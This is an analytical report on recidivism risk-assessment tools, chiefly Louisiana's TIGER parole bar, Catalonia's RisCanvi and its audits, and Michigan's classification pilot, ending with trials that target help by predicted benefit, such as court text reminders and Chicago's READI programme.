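Researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU) built TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry) to direct help to the people most likely to return to prison. A Louisiana prisoner with a moderate or high TIGER risk rating now generally cannot ask the parole board for release, whatever he has done in prison. In contrast, a federal prisoner whose PATTERN score is too high can still ask a warden to let him use his credits.

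### A tool for deciding who gets help

Louisiana introduced a risk and needs assessment in 2005. The Louisiana Department of Corrections' *Transition Reentry* describes such an assessment as the basis for each person's case plan. The early tool, LARNA, had only 13 questions. TIGER grew out of a 2014 federal initiative to help states reduce their prison populations, and a federal grant of $1.75 million paid for it. Keith Nordyke, a lawyer who created it with the sociologist Ed Shihadeh, told ProPublica and its partner Verite News that the aim was to "treat criminal thinking". Prisons would concentrate addiction counselling, therapy and job training on the highest-risk people, much as the risk-need-responsivity doctrine recommends.

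The researchers worked from 15 years of records on more than 100,000 people released from Louisiana prisons, according to LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021). Tim Reling, who was developing newer versions for men and women, described the method as logistic regression with ten-fold cross-validation. In ten-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the records into ten parts, fit the weights on nine and test them on the tenth, repeating this until every part has been used for testing. This guards against weights that fit only the cases used to choose them.

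Most of TIGER's inputs concern the past. According to ProPublica, they include the person's crimes, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and earlier parole revocations. The score doesn't count anything a prisoner does to rehabilitate himself, whereas PATTERN takes off some points for courses. The wider toolset also assessed needs, such as mental health and past drug use, to help parole officers plan their work. An official at the corrections department warned that low-risk people with high needs would become high-risk if nobody dealt with those needs.

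LSU put TIGER's accuracy at 80% or more and LARNA's at 62%, a figure Shihadeh called "about a coin flip". He had a point, because when 47% of people return to prison within five years, as they once did in Louisiana, predicting that nobody will return is right 53% of the time. An accuracy of 80% would be a large improvement if it refers to the same outcome, but LSU did not specify the outcome or the follow-up period.

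In the records, no one released after a second-degree murder conviction had returned to prison, and Nordyke concluded that a murderer makes a safer neighbour than a drug user. A forecast of return to prison measures the likelihood of return, not how much harm the person would do, so someone with several drug convictions can easily score worse than someone who has killed.

Officials began using TIGER in parole decisions in 2018. Some board members refused to parole anyone with a moderate or high rating. Others, including former judge Tony Marabella, treated the rating as one factor among several. Marabella told ProPublica that he cared more about what people had accomplished in prison.

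### How the 2024 law changed the rating's role

A low-risk rating has been part of Louisiana's parole law since Louisiana Legislature's *HB No. 195* (2010), several years before TIGER existed. At first, the rating only made parole easier. Under the earlier rules, reproduced in Justia's *2020 Louisiana Laws* (2020), a panel of three could parole any eligible prisoner by a unanimous vote. Two votes were enough if the prisoner had no sex offence and met a list of conditions, including a low-risk rating.

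Louisiana Legislature's *Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024) made a revised list compulsory from August 1, 2024, and kept the unanimous vote as well:

| | Before | Since August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes on a panel of three | Three, or two for people who met the conditions | Three |
| Low-risk rating | A condition of the two-vote route | Required |
| Time without a major disciplinary offence | 12 months for the two-vote route | 36 months, required |
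| Drug treatment where relevant, pre-release course where available | Conditions of the two-vote route | Required |

The law therefore still requires rehabilitation, but a moderate rating bars parole regardless of what a prisoner has achieved. The law also uses only TIGER's risk level, not its needs assessment. COMPAS likewise moved from treatment into punishment, but Wisconsin's judges can disagree with its scores, a discretion Louisiana's parole board lacks with TIGER.

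The law now in force, the Louisiana Legislature's *RS 15:574.2*, requires a low rating from any "validated risk assessment instrument" that the head of the corrections department has approved. It doesn't mention TIGER, so the department could presumably switch to a tool that takes account of courses and behaviour without a change in the law. The statute also required the department to plan for a risk and needs tool that would guide treatment, so it keeps the older aim alongside the new bar.

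A separate law, the Louisiana Legislature's *Act 6 (HB 9)* (2024), ended parole for crimes committed on or after August 1, 2024. Its exceptions include some people serving life for crimes they committed as children, and the legislature has since added one for medical parole. TIGER's bar therefore mostly affects people in prison for earlier crimes and will matter less as they leave prison.

About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, were rated moderate or high risk when ProPublica investigated in 2025, though some would have been ineligible for parole whatever their rating. Seven criminal justice experts said no other state used risk scores to automatically bar large parts of its prison population from parole.

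### Calvin Alexander and Alonzo Allen

Calvin Alexander was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, and had served more than half of a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had kept a clean disciplinary record, trained in a trade, attended anger management classes and signed up for drug treatment. Two months before his parole hearing, scheduled for September 2024, prison officials told him by letter that he was no longer eligible because TIGER rated him a moderate risk. Earlier parole violations weigh heavily in the score, and Alexander had broken the terms of his parole decades before by drinking and staying out after curfew.

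Alonzo Allen had the same rating and a similar criminal history when he went before the board in 2021. He was serving 40 years for drug offences and carrying a gun, and the state had twice revoked his parole. But his warden praised his work on his addictions and told the board that he kept taking classes after he had earned the maximum time off for good behaviour. One member asked whether the instrument might be wrong about him. Allen said it was, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was sober, worked full time as a truck driver and had not violated his parole.

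Allen's success is consistent with his rating. If 40 of every 100 people with his score reoffend, he may be one of the other 60. His hearing let the board look for signs of which group he was in. A useful test of the board's judgment would compare moderate-risk people it paroled between 2018 and 2024 with moderate-risk people who left prison in other ways. If the paroled group reoffended much less, the board members were adding information that the score lacked, although supervision could explain part of the difference. Neither the board nor the university seems to have published that comparison.

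### How much of the fall in paroles is due to the score

Governor Jeff Landry, who campaigned for stricter parole, took office in January 2024. The parole board freed 858 people in the two years before that and 185 in the two years after, according to a later ProPublica analysis. The Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* lists the same total for the later period, with 71 paroles in 2024 and 114 in 2025.

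| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 1,785 | 714 | −60% |
| Share of hearings that led to parole | 48% | 26% | −46% |
| People paroled | 858 | 185 | −78% |

The board would have paroled about 340 people if only the number of hearings had fallen, and about 460 if only the success rate had fallen. The score can keep a prisoner from getting a hearing, but it can't explain why panels refuse people who do get one. If anything, screening out everyone above low risk should have raised the success rate.

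That rate fell for other reasons. A single member can now block any parole, and Landry has appointed five of the seven members. Two of his appointees voted for release in about 21% of cases, while the chair, whom his predecessor appointed, did so nearly twice as often. Tyrone Charles had served three decades for an armed robbery he committed at about 20. The board denied him parole in July 2025 because one of three members voted against him. He had presumably met the low-risk condition, or he would not have had a hearing.

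The score's effect on the number of hearings is harder to estimate. Between August 1 and December 13, 2024, officials cancelled at least 70 hearings because of risk ratings. At that pace they would have cancelled about 270 by the end of 2025, a quarter of the drop in hearings. The true share may well be higher, because the count leaves out people who never applied once they knew they were barred. But some of those people would also have failed the new three-year disciplinary rule, and hearings had already fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023.

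The board's director attributes part of the decline to laws passed in 2017, which made more people eligible for release. Once those people had left, fewer candidates remained, and a larger share of them had committed violent crimes. The parole board reports that people convicted of violent crimes made up about 43% of prisoners in 2012 and more than 55% in 2025.

LSU, however, had said in 2021 that its work had helped reduce the state's prison population by almost a quarter, from more than 35,000 in 2017 to fewer than 27,000, and was saving over $150 million a year. The 2017 laws are an obvious alternative explanation, and the pandemic also reduced prison numbers across the country. The savings figure seems to come from multiplying a drop of 9,000 prisoners by the average cost of holding one. This calculation attributes the whole fall to reform and probably overstates the savings, since a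 prison still needs its guards when a few beds are empty.

The university also pointed to a drop in the five-year rate of return to prison, from 47% to 42%. But officials had used TIGER for only about three years by then, so those figures mostly cover the period before TIGER. A charity that supports former prisoners had a rate below 2%, but it used TIGER to help choose its clients and considered high-risk people a poor fit for its programme.

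TIGER may still have helped some people get out. LARNA rated most prisoners as medium risk, which Shihadeh thought had kept nearly all of them in prison, while TIGER rated most of them towards the low end. A low rating might have reassured a board member who was nervous about releasing someone. This could plausibly have increased paroles, but nobody seems to have measured the effect.

The Crime and Justice Institute, a research organisation, projects that the restrictions on parole will double the prison population by 2034 and require about $2 billion of new prisons (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026, *Louisiana’s Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More*). The projection covers all the restrictions, including the end of parole for new crimes, so it is not an estimate of what TIGER's bar alone costs. The prison population rose by about 1,700 in Landry's first two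 years. Paroles fell by 673, which could account for at most about 40% of that increase.

### The case for the law and the constitutional objection

State Senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the bill, argued that hopeless applications were delaying the cases of people who deserved release. The fall in hearings since 2016 makes this hard to believe. In the two years before Landry took office, the board held about 17 hearings a week, though the law requires its seven members to work full time.

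Landry called early release an insult to victims and said that people let out of prison "come back into the system again and again". According to state figures cited by ProPublica, 22.2% of people released on parole returned within five years, compared with 40.3% of those released at the end of their sentences. This gap suggests that parole board members were fairly good at choosing whom to release, which weakens the argument for taking that choice away from them. The board treats a similar gap as evidence that careful review and supervision reduce reoffending, but it isn't good evidence of that, because the board chose people it expected to do well.

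Supporters could make a better argument from consistency. Board members differ widely in how often they vote for parole, whereas two people with the same record get the same score. But most of this advantage is lost under Act 11, which keeps the vote and requires it to be unanimous. Two prisoners with identical low ratings can still get different decisions, depending on which members hear their cases.

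The bar incapacitates many prisoners for longer but does not prevent their release. Some leave later through "good time", which shortens a sentence for good behaviour without a parole decision. In the 2025 fiscal year the board began reviewing these prisoners' risks and needs to see whether particular supervision conditions would help them. The board now considers their needs after their risk rating has kept them in prison longer.

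Louisiana pays about $37,000 a year to keep someone in prison, compared with about $2,200 for parole supervision. Alexander had five years left in 2025. If he serves all of them, the state will spend about $174,000 more than it would have spent supervising him. He is nearly blind and uses a wheelchair, so keeping him in prison probably prevents little crime.

The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 208* (2025), which both chambers passed, allows parole for deportation without requiring a low-risk rating, if the governor and the local district attorney approve. It excludes people serving time for sex offences and serious violence. Not requiring the rating fits an aim of incapacitation, since someone who has been removed from Louisiana can't commit crimes there.

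Megan Stevenson, who co-wrote the study of Virginia's judges, told ProPublica that TIGER's inputs put poor and black prisoners at a disadvantage. Work history counts against people who grew up with fewer jobs nearby. Drug convictions count against black people, whom police arrest more often even though black and white people use illegal drugs at about the same rate.

The US Constitution forbids laws that increase the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it. Sonja Starr, a law professor who criticised risk scores at sentencing, argues that Louisiana's law appears to do this, because the chance of parole has traditionally been part of a sentence. The state could reply that parole was always at the board's discretion, so nobody has lost anything he was entitled to. Under Act 11, even a decision in a prisoner's favour gives him no right to release.

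Clarke's *Change in Texas Parole Law May Be Ex Post Facto Violation* describes a similar objection by Richard Kyles, whom a Texas court sentenced to life in 1975. He had needed votes from a simple majority of a parole panel, but a later law required two-thirds of the whole board. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas and Louisiana, held that applying the new rule to him might be unconstitutional. Louisiana's change is harsher for people like Alexander, who once needed three votes for parole and now cannot get the board to vote on their release. But Kyles's case did not involve a risk score, and no court appears to have ruled on the challenge to Louisiana's use of TIGER.

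### Michigan's pilot

Cartwright (2026) reports in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* that Michigan plans to start testing a new way of assigning security levels at some men's prisons on December 1, 2026. The new method will rely partly on predictions of violence. The state's four security levels affect how freely prisoners move, how closely staff watch them and what activities they can join. People at lower levels can have more access to job training and higher education. A man predicted to be violent could therefore miss out on a course, even if it would have made him less violent.

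The state wants to reduce a real danger. According to CBS News, assaults on prison employees in Michigan rose from 299 in 2024 to 355 in 2025, and assaults on prisoners rose from 481 to 527. Separating violent people from those they might hurt is a reasonable response, whether or not a course would also help.

Unlike TIGER, the new system is supposed to use current information and update its predictions continuously, so good behaviour may lower a man's level. The corrections department expects the system to predict violence about 30% more accurately, but the department's announcement did not explain the figure. It might mean, for example, that staff would identify 26 rather than 20 of every 100 men who later attack someone. The state has not disclosed the system's inputs or whether staff can override its results.

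The non-profit Recidiviz is helping to develop the system and describes its wider work in Michigan as a way to reduce incarceration safely. It uses AI in its broader platform, though Michigan has not described the classification tool as AI.

Past security levels could distort the predictions, much as intensive care made asthma patients look low-risk in the hospital example. Men under tight restrictions have fewer chances to attack anyone, so their records may understate the danger they would pose elsewhere. But crowding them together with other violent men could also provoke fights and make their records overstate that danger.

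The loss of courses is easier to fix. The Michigan Department of Corrections promised in *MDOC prioritizes prisoner behavior through new evidence based programming strategies* (2026) to move more programme staff to higher security levels, where behaviour tends to be worse. If enough staff move, a prisoner whose score raises his security level could get more help instead of less.

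## RisCanvi in Catalonia: risk scores where the law requires rehabilitation

Article 25.2 of the Spanish constitution directs prison sentences towards re-education and social reintegration. Catalonia, which runs its own prisons, has scored prisoners' risk since 2009 with a tool called RisCanvi ("risk change" in Catalan). Catalonia's experience helps to show whether a legal duty to rehabilitate changes how officials use risk scores.

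### What the duty requires

Spain once moved prisoners through fixed stages as they served their time. Staff now assess each prisoner individually and assign a grade, from closed conditions to semi-liberty (Alemán Aróstegui, 2023, *El uso del RisCanvi en la toma de decisiones penitenciarias*). Article 72.4 of the 1979 prison law forbids keeping prisoners in a stricter grade once their progress in treatment merits a better one. Louisiana's parole law, by contrast, does not allow any amount of progress to offset a moderate risk rating.

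But Spanish law also requires a forecast. Under article 67, a report near the end of a sentence must include a "probability judgment" about the person's future behaviour, which officials consider when deciding on parole. The Constitutional Court has long held that article 25.2 guides prison policy but does not create an individual right or make rehabilitation the only legitimate purpose of prison. So a prison service can refuse leave to someone it thinks dangerous without obviously breaching the constitution.

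This can work against rehabilitation. A 2019 Catalan government study found that people who left prison gradually, through semi-liberty or parole, reoffended less than people who served their whole sentence in ordinary conditions. As with Louisiana's parolees, some of that difference must come from selection. But if gradual release also reduces reoffending, the people judged most dangerous miss that benefit and are still released when their sentences end. Catalan officials seem to have recognised the problem. In 2019 they introduced a special procedure for releasing people at high risk of violent reoffending, which Alemán Aróstegui describes as an attempt to limit the harm of an abrupt release.

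### From interview to score

Eticas, which audits algorithms, cites public documents from 2009 that give RisCanvi's ultimate aim as improving the treatment of prisoners. Public safety also mattered, as the tool followed an outcry over temporary release for notorious rapists, according to Civio's *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases*.

Psychologists, social workers and other staff are supposed to assess each prisoner every six months. A short version with 10 items classifies risk as high or low. Prisoners with a high result are then assessed with the full version, which has 43 items and three risk levels. Violent offenders go straight to the full version. RisCanvi covers five outcomes: self-harm, violence in prison, breaking the terms of a sentence (by not returning from leave, for example), violent reoffending and reoffending in general. Officials use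 the results when considering leave, transfers, changes of grade and parole, and when planning rehabilitation programmes.

Antonio Andrés Pueyo, one of the tool's creators, told AlgorithmWatch that much of the design came from the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (*In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*). Of RisCanvi's 43 items, 23 are officially classed as dynamic, including drug use, criminal friends and attitudes. Some of the labels are odd. The distance between a prisoner's home and his prison counts as dynamic, though he can do little about it. Problems at work and severe mental disorder count as static, though training or treatment might help with either.

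The Catalan government commissioned an audit from a data company, which read the source code and rebuilt the formulas. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024) explains that experts chose the weights for violent reoffending, violence in prison and self-harm by hand in 2010. The other two outcomes have used logistic regression since a 2017 revision. The short version's formula for violence in prison is simple:

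| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Convicted, not awaiting trial | −3 |
| History of violence | 3 |
| Behaviour problems in prison | 3 |
| Problems with drugs or alcohol | 3 |
| Lack of money | 2 |

The cut-off for high risk is 5 points. A convicted man with a violent past and a drink problem has 3. If he is also poor, he has 5. The immediate consequence is only a full assessment, but that assessment also includes lack of money as an item. Kelly Hannah-Moffat worried that this kind of need would become a reason for control.

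### How often staff disagree

Jordi Camps, who headed the Catalan justice department's rehabilitation service, told AlgorithmWatch that the result is only a guide, and that prisoners can be released despite a high score or refused release despite a low one. But he said the staff who validate the results agree with the algorithm in at least 95% of cases. Wisconsin's corrections department, by comparison, expected its staff to disagree with COMPAS about 10% of the time.

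The 95% agreement rate overstates how far staff defer to the score, because they supply some of the judgements that go into it, such as whether a prisoner is hostile or irresponsible. The rate also doesn't show which results staff change. If 100 of every 1,000 assessments come out as high risk and staff change 50 results in all, they could be lowering half of the high ratings or almost none of them.

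Correcting a score doesn't always protect the prisoner. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* describes several reported cases in which staff lowered a high score and gave their reasons, but prosecutors cited the original score to oppose parole. In March 2026 the newspaper Público published an article by P. Jimenez Arandia on how the algorithm hinders the reintegration of vulnerable prisoners. Reporters funded by Journalismfund.eu, who reconstructed the algorithm for El Confidencial in 2024, concluded from interviews that the predictions play a decisive role in judges' decisions, though interviews can't establish what the judges would have done without a score. The scores reached the courts much as in Paul Zilly's case in Wisconsin, where a score meant for corrections staff was used in court.

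According to Civio, a University of Valencia report coordinated by Martínez Garay (2025) found that RisCanvi was particularly biased against poor people, people with mental illness and drug addicts. People in these groups often have the greatest needs.

### Two audits with different verdicts

To test how well RisCanvi predicts reoffending, Dribia Data Research used about 2,250 full assessments of people whom researchers followed from their release from prison in 2015 until 2020. The AUC was 0.65 for reoffending in general and 0.68 for violent reoffending, which the auditors considered comparable to the results of tools abroad. The computer scientist Carlos Castillo told El País (2021) that people given the same 43 items predict about as well as the algorithm. He thought RisCanvi's main strength was the choice of items, more than the calculation.

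The error rates matter more for decisions about confinement. The audit's figures imply that about 68 of every 1,000 people released would return to prison for a violent crime. RisCanvi would have rated 19 of them as high risk, along with 93 people who would not return for violence. An official who kept all 112 in prison would hold about five people unnecessarily for each one who would have returned for a violent crime. RisCanvi would have rated the other 49 violent reoffenders as low or medium risk, and the audit does not treat a medium rating as a warning.

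The auditors also found that the software was poorly maintained. It had no documentation, and any change depended on one outside consultant. In the short version's formula for predicting who would breach their sentence, the cut-off was 0.97 in the code but 3.20 in the documents. The formula identified none of the people who went on to do so. The full version showed no serious bias by sex, age or nationality, but the short version made more errors in predicting reoffending for foreigners.

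Dribia recommended adopting a newer machine-learning model, publishing the code and reporting accuracy at least every six months. Its trial model gave a high rating to a larger share of the people who went on to reoffend or cause an incident, by 10 to 20 percentage points, with the same level of false alarms. Alternatively, it could identify as many of these people as the current model does with 20 to 50% fewer false alarms. The auditors advised against letting the algorithm's designers choose the cut-offs alone, because the choice requires knowing how officials use the tool.

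Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice*, produced with the human rights group Irídia, is much harsher. Its auditors worked from outside, interviewing prisoners and staff and comparing public data on prisoners and reoffending with RisCanvi's risk factors. They judged the tool unreliable and unfair, and called some links between risk factors arbitrary. Dribia had the code and individual outcomes, so its evidence on accuracy is better, but its statistics don't cover how well people understood the tool. The Eticas interviews found that prisoners often didn't know their risk level, so they could hardly work to lower it, and often had no legal help to challenge it. Lawyers and psychologists often didn't fully understand the tool either.

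### Equally accurate models, different ratings

Castillo and Ashwin Singh, who wrote the June 2026 study that describes the Público cases, asked how far a prisoner's rating depends on the choice of formula. They used records of 17,542 releases from Catalan prisons between 2010 and 2019, about 17 times as many as in RisCanvi's training data. They built points systems to predict whether a person would commit a new crime within five years of release and return to prison for it. The weights were whole numbers and could not be negative, so progress on a dynamic item could never raise a score. The current tool lacks this guarantee. A weight could be zero, however, so progress might not lower the score either.

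Their search produced 78 models with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups. When tested on 1,881 people released in 2019, all 78 models classified roughly 70% of them the same way. The classification of the other 30%, mostly people close to the cut-off, depended on which model was used.

If *r* of *K* models predict that a person will return to prison, the share of pairs of models that disagree about him is

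*r*(*K* − *r*) / [*K*(*K* − 1) / 2]

Across everyone in the test, two models picked at random disagreed 9% of the time. All the disagreement concerned 30% of the people, so for those people, two models disagreed about 30% of the time on average. This is close to the rate when 78 models split 15 to 63, where about 31% of pairs disagree.

Singh and Castillo propose resolving the doubt in the prisoner's favour. If even one of the 78 models predicts that he will stay out of prison, he gets the lower rating. This rule did better on balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of returners and non-returners classified correctly) than combining the models or picking one at random. For 1,000 people released in 2019, the results come to roughly this:

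| | Returned to prison, rated high | Returned, not rated high | Stayed out, rated high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current RisCanvi | 46 | 244 | 37 |
| Lowest-risk rule | 200 | 90 | 197 |

The rule is lenient compared with the other new models but would give a high rating to 397 people, compared with 83 under the current formula. If officials continued to refuse leave to people rated high, a reform intended to favour prisoners could keep many more of them inside, and half of those additional people would not have returned to prison. A higher cut-off would reduce the number kept inside. If a high rating led to help, the change would look much better, because help would reach 154 more of the people who returned to prison.

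### Whether RisCanvi tracks rehabilitation

Singh and Castillo also object that RisCanvi provides little information about how prisons meet people's rehabilitative needs from day to day, and this is true of its 43 items. If a man's drug problem appears in two assessments a year apart, he may have refused treatment, spent the year on a waiting list or finished a course that didn't work. None of the items records whether the prison offered him treatment, though one counts a poor response to psychological or psychiatric treatment against him. Prison staff may well keep such information elsewhere, but a judge would not learn it from the risk level.

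Assessments are also less regular than the six-month rule suggests. Singh and Castillo found that complete assessments were reliably available only near the end of a prisoner's sentence, too late to guide most of the treatment. Andrés Pueyo and David Férez-Mangas studied 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 and found that 79% had no valid assessment at the time, according to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025). The justice department replied that some of these prisoners had just arrived or were awaiting trial, and that others had not yet had the full version. In December 2024, 80% of Catalonia's 8,488 prisoners had an assessment of some kind.

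The department defends the tool's accuracy, telling Ara that the external audit had found a "robust predictive capacity" and that RisCanvi is right 75 to 80% of the time. For general reoffending this is modest, since a prediction that nobody released in 2019 would return to prison would have been right for 71% of them. Officials changed the cut-offs in 2011, added general reoffending in the 2017 revision and planned a recalibration for 2025. Andrés Pueyo wants them to revise the risk factors too, because many prisoners with low ratings had been violent. He also found prisoners with high ratings who had not been violent, but could not tell whether precautions had stopped them.

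The rest of Spain is under the same constitutional duty but uses a cruder tool for temporary release, a ten-factor table from 1993. The government commissioned it after a notorious triple murder in which one of the perpetrators had absconded from temporary release. By Civio's account, the table gives the maximum risk score to any prisoner from outside the EU with no ties to Spain, even if every other factor is favourable, although the original sample of nearly 1,500 included only 83 such people. Prisoners also score as riskier if they have never had temporary release, which makes it harder to get the first time. The psychologist who led the work, Miguel Clemente, says officials set the thresholds lower than he proposed to let fewer people out, "even if it is at the cost of their rehabilitation". The prison service says the table does not determine its staff's decisions. But provincial courts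 relied on it in 206 of 250 rulings from 2024 that cited it, and 37 of those 206 went against the prison's recommendation. RisCanvi at least measures many things that can change, and its managers have revised it.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The European Union's AI Act treats AI systems for assessing the risk of reoffending as high-risk when law enforcement authorities use them. Those authorities include bodies that carry out criminal penalties. The Act may not cover all of RisCanvi, because it is not meant for software that only follows rules written by people, and experts set the weights for violent reoffending by hand. Dribia Data Research counts only RisCanvi's two regression formulas as AI.

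For high-risk systems, the Act requires risk management, suitable data, documentation, human oversight and adequate accuracy. Articles 17 and 72 add quality management and monitoring after the system is in use. Many of these duties refer to the system's "intended purpose", the use the provider specifies in its instructions and technical documents, including the context and conditions. Deployers must follow the instructions.

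This could help with the parole cases that Público reported. If the instructions allowed only the level validated by staff to be used, a prosecutor who quoted the original score would be using RisCanvi outside its intended purpose. But the prosecutor may not count as the system's deployer, and the Catalan government, which built RisCanvi for its own use, could define the purpose broadly enough to include opposing parole. The Act requires a provider to state a purpose and test the system against it, but does not require that purpose to be rehabilitation.

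Few of these duties bind RisCanvi yet. Since February 2025 the Act has banned predicting crime solely from profiling or personality traits, but the ban probably doesn't apply to a tool that also uses criminal records and leaves the decision to staff. The high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply, unless they significantly change the design first. Eticas reports that RisCanvi fails the Act's transparency and oversight requirements, but most of these failures are not yet breaches.

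Data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions, but the law professor Alejandro Huergo told AlgorithmWatch that it has "a big hole" for tools like RisCanvi, because officials formally make the decision. The AI Act's timetable also creates an incentive to keep the weights from 2010. Replacing the formulas, as both Dribia and Singh and Castillo recommend, would probably count as a significant change and bring the new duties forward.

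## Predicting who benefits from help instead of who will reoffend

Neither RisCanvi's current formulas nor the models Singh and Castillo propose would estimate whether a drug course would help a particular prisoner. A developer could try to build a tool that estimates how much a given kind of help would lower each person's chance of a bad outcome. Officials could then give that help to the people whose chance would fall most. In 2018, Barabas and colleagues called for causal methods in place of prediction. Trials on missed court dates and gun violence supply some of the evidence such a tool would need, although none of them assigned help by its estimated effect on each person.

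### From a trial to a rule

Suppose a county randomly chooses 1,000 of 2,000 defendants to get a ride to court. The two groups should then be alike on average, even in things nobody recorded. If 30% of the defendants offered rides and 38% of the others miss court, the rides reduced the share who missed court by about 8 percentage points.

That average may conceal a large difference between people:

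| Defendants | Miss court without a lift | Miss court with a lift | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half with a car | 42% | 42% | 0 points |
| Half without a car | 34% | 18% | 16 points |

In this example, car owners are more likely to miss hearings, perhaps because more of them have jobs that clash with the hearing times, but a lift doesn't help them attend. A county that gave lifts to the people with the highest risk scores would waste them on car owners.

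Trials record dozens of characteristics, and few participants share the same combination, so researchers use models to estimate how much each person would benefit from help. A simple method is to fit one model of reoffending to the people who got help and another to those who didn't. For each new person, the estimated benefit is the second model's predicted risk minus the first's.

Either model may be wrong. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, use a "doubly robust" method that corrects the predictions with real outcomes. Let *m* be a person's predicted chance of missing court with a lift, *Y* be 1 if he missed it and 0 if not, and *π* be the chance that the lottery gave him a lift. His corrected outcome with a lift is

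*m* + (*Y* − *m*) / *π* if he got one, and *m* if he didn't

Suppose the model predicts a rate of 30% with a lift for a group of similar people, the true rate is 20%, and half of them got lifts. The average corrected outcome for people who got lifts is 0.30 + (0.20 − 0.30)/0.5 = 0.10. The others keep 0.30, so the average for the whole group is 0.20, which is the true rate. Researchers do the same for the outcome without a lift and take the difference. The corrected numbers are useless for any one person (they can be negative or above 1), but their average over many similar people is accurate.

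With *K* places on a programme, and *d*ᵢ equal to 1 for each person who gets one, the rule is to choose the *d*ᵢ that

maximise Σ *d*ᵢ × benefit(*x*ᵢ), subject to Σ *d*ᵢ ≤ *K*

This is the New York bail calculation with benefit in place of risk, except that a place should stay empty if the programme would harm everyone left on the list. Researchers can test the rule on trial participants whose data they did not use to build the model. Among the people the rule would have chosen, they compare those who happened to get help with those who did not. They can test a ranking by risk in the same way, and the rule that shows the larger benefit from help makes better use of the places.

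### Court reminders

Courts usually respond to a missed hearing with an arrest warrant, as if the person had decided not to come. In 2015, about 40% of people in New York City with a summons for a low-level offence, such as drinking in public, missed their court date. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020), in *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court*, tested whether many of them had forgotten or never noticed the date.

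The city's old summons form had the court date near the bottom and mentioned the warrant only on the back. A new form put the date at the top and the warrant warning in bold on the front. Each police officer switched when the old pad ran out or a supervisor handed out new ones, so the researchers compared the last people each officer gave an old form with the first people given a new one. The new form reduced missed hearings by 6.2 percentage points, from 47%. People were not randomly assigned to a form, but the two groups had similar records and offences.

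A randomised trial tested text messages on about 23,000 people who had given the police a phone number. Among those who got no messages, 37.9% missed court. Three texts in the week before the hearing cut that by 8 percentage points on average. A version that warned people of the warrant and prompted them to plan the trip cut it by 9.9 points. Fishbane and colleagues credit the form and the texts together with preventing 30,000 warrants over three years.

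Few of these people would have faced jail before trial, so the results don't carry over directly to the defendants in the New York bail study. A later trial gets closer. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates*, randomly assigned 5,709 clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California, some of them facing felony charges:

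| Outcome | No reminders | Reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant at the first court date | 12.1% | 9.7% |
| Warrant at any court date | 20.7% | 17.6% |
| Jail for missing court | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The county would need to remind about 71 clients to keep one of them out of jail. At roughly 60 cents per client, that would cost about $43, not counting the cost of building the system. Of the five earlier trials of text reminders that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues list, two found clear reductions, two found reductions that could have been chance, and one found slightly more warrants among people who got texts, which could also have been chance.

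About half of the clients who got reminders replied to confirm that they would come. Only 2.9% of them got a warrant at their first court date, compared with 16.8% of those who didn't reply. Whether a client replied is therefore useful for predicting warrants, but this doesn't show that replying helps, because people who answer texts from their lawyer's office may be likely to turn up anyway.

A text reminder costs 60 cents, so a court can send one to everybody and hardly needs to predict who will benefit. Such predictions become useful when help is expensive or scarce, or when it might do harm. For example, a text won't help someone who has no transport or child care, and a court that can afford only a few lifts has to find the people who need them.

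### READI Chicago

Chicago's Rapid Employment and Development Initiative (READI) used a forecast of gun violence to choose men for jobs and therapy. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial of the programme with 2,456 men in five of the city's most violent neighbourhoods. READI offered up to 18 months of paid work, starting with jobs such as cleaning parks or packing meals for food pantries. Three mornings a week, the men attended cognitive behavioural therapy aimed at the quick, angry thoughts that can turn an argument into a shooting. Outreach workers looked for the men and persuaded them to join, sometimes after negotiating a truce with rivals who were already in the programme.

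Men entered the trial by three routes. An algorithm used police records to identify the men most likely to be involved in a violent gun crime within 18 months. Outreach workers referred men they knew. Staff also recruited a smaller group who were leaving jail or on parole. Within each route, a lottery decided who got an offer.

The algorithm predicted whether someone would be arrested for a gun crime or be the victim of one. This target makes good sense for a programme that offers help, but it would be perverse for a tool used to decide whom to lock up, since a person could get a longer sentence for being at risk of getting shot.

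The referral system predicted the risk of violence very well. More than a third of the men had already been shot. Over the next 20 months, there were 11 shootings or killings for every 100 men in the control group, 52 times the rate for the average Chicagoan.

Whether READI reduced the violence is less clear. Only 55% of the men with an offer ever started, and men who never came can't have gained much. Bhatt and colleagues therefore estimate the effect on participants, which is roughly

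effect on participants = effect of an offer / share who took it up

The table gives approximate rates implied by their results. The outreach figures per 100 participants come from the UChicago Crime Lab (2023). The *p*-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if READI did nothing, adjusted for the number of outcomes tested.

| Per 100 participants over 20 months | Without READI | With READI | Adjusted *p* |
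|---|---|---|---|
| All: arrests for shootings and homicides | 3.4 | 1.2 | 0.13 |
| All: times shot or killed | 10.8 | 9.5 | 0.8 |
| All: arrests for other serious violence | 5.5 | 6.1 | 0.7 |
| Outreach referrals: arrests for shootings and homicides | 4.2 | 0.9 | 0.03 |
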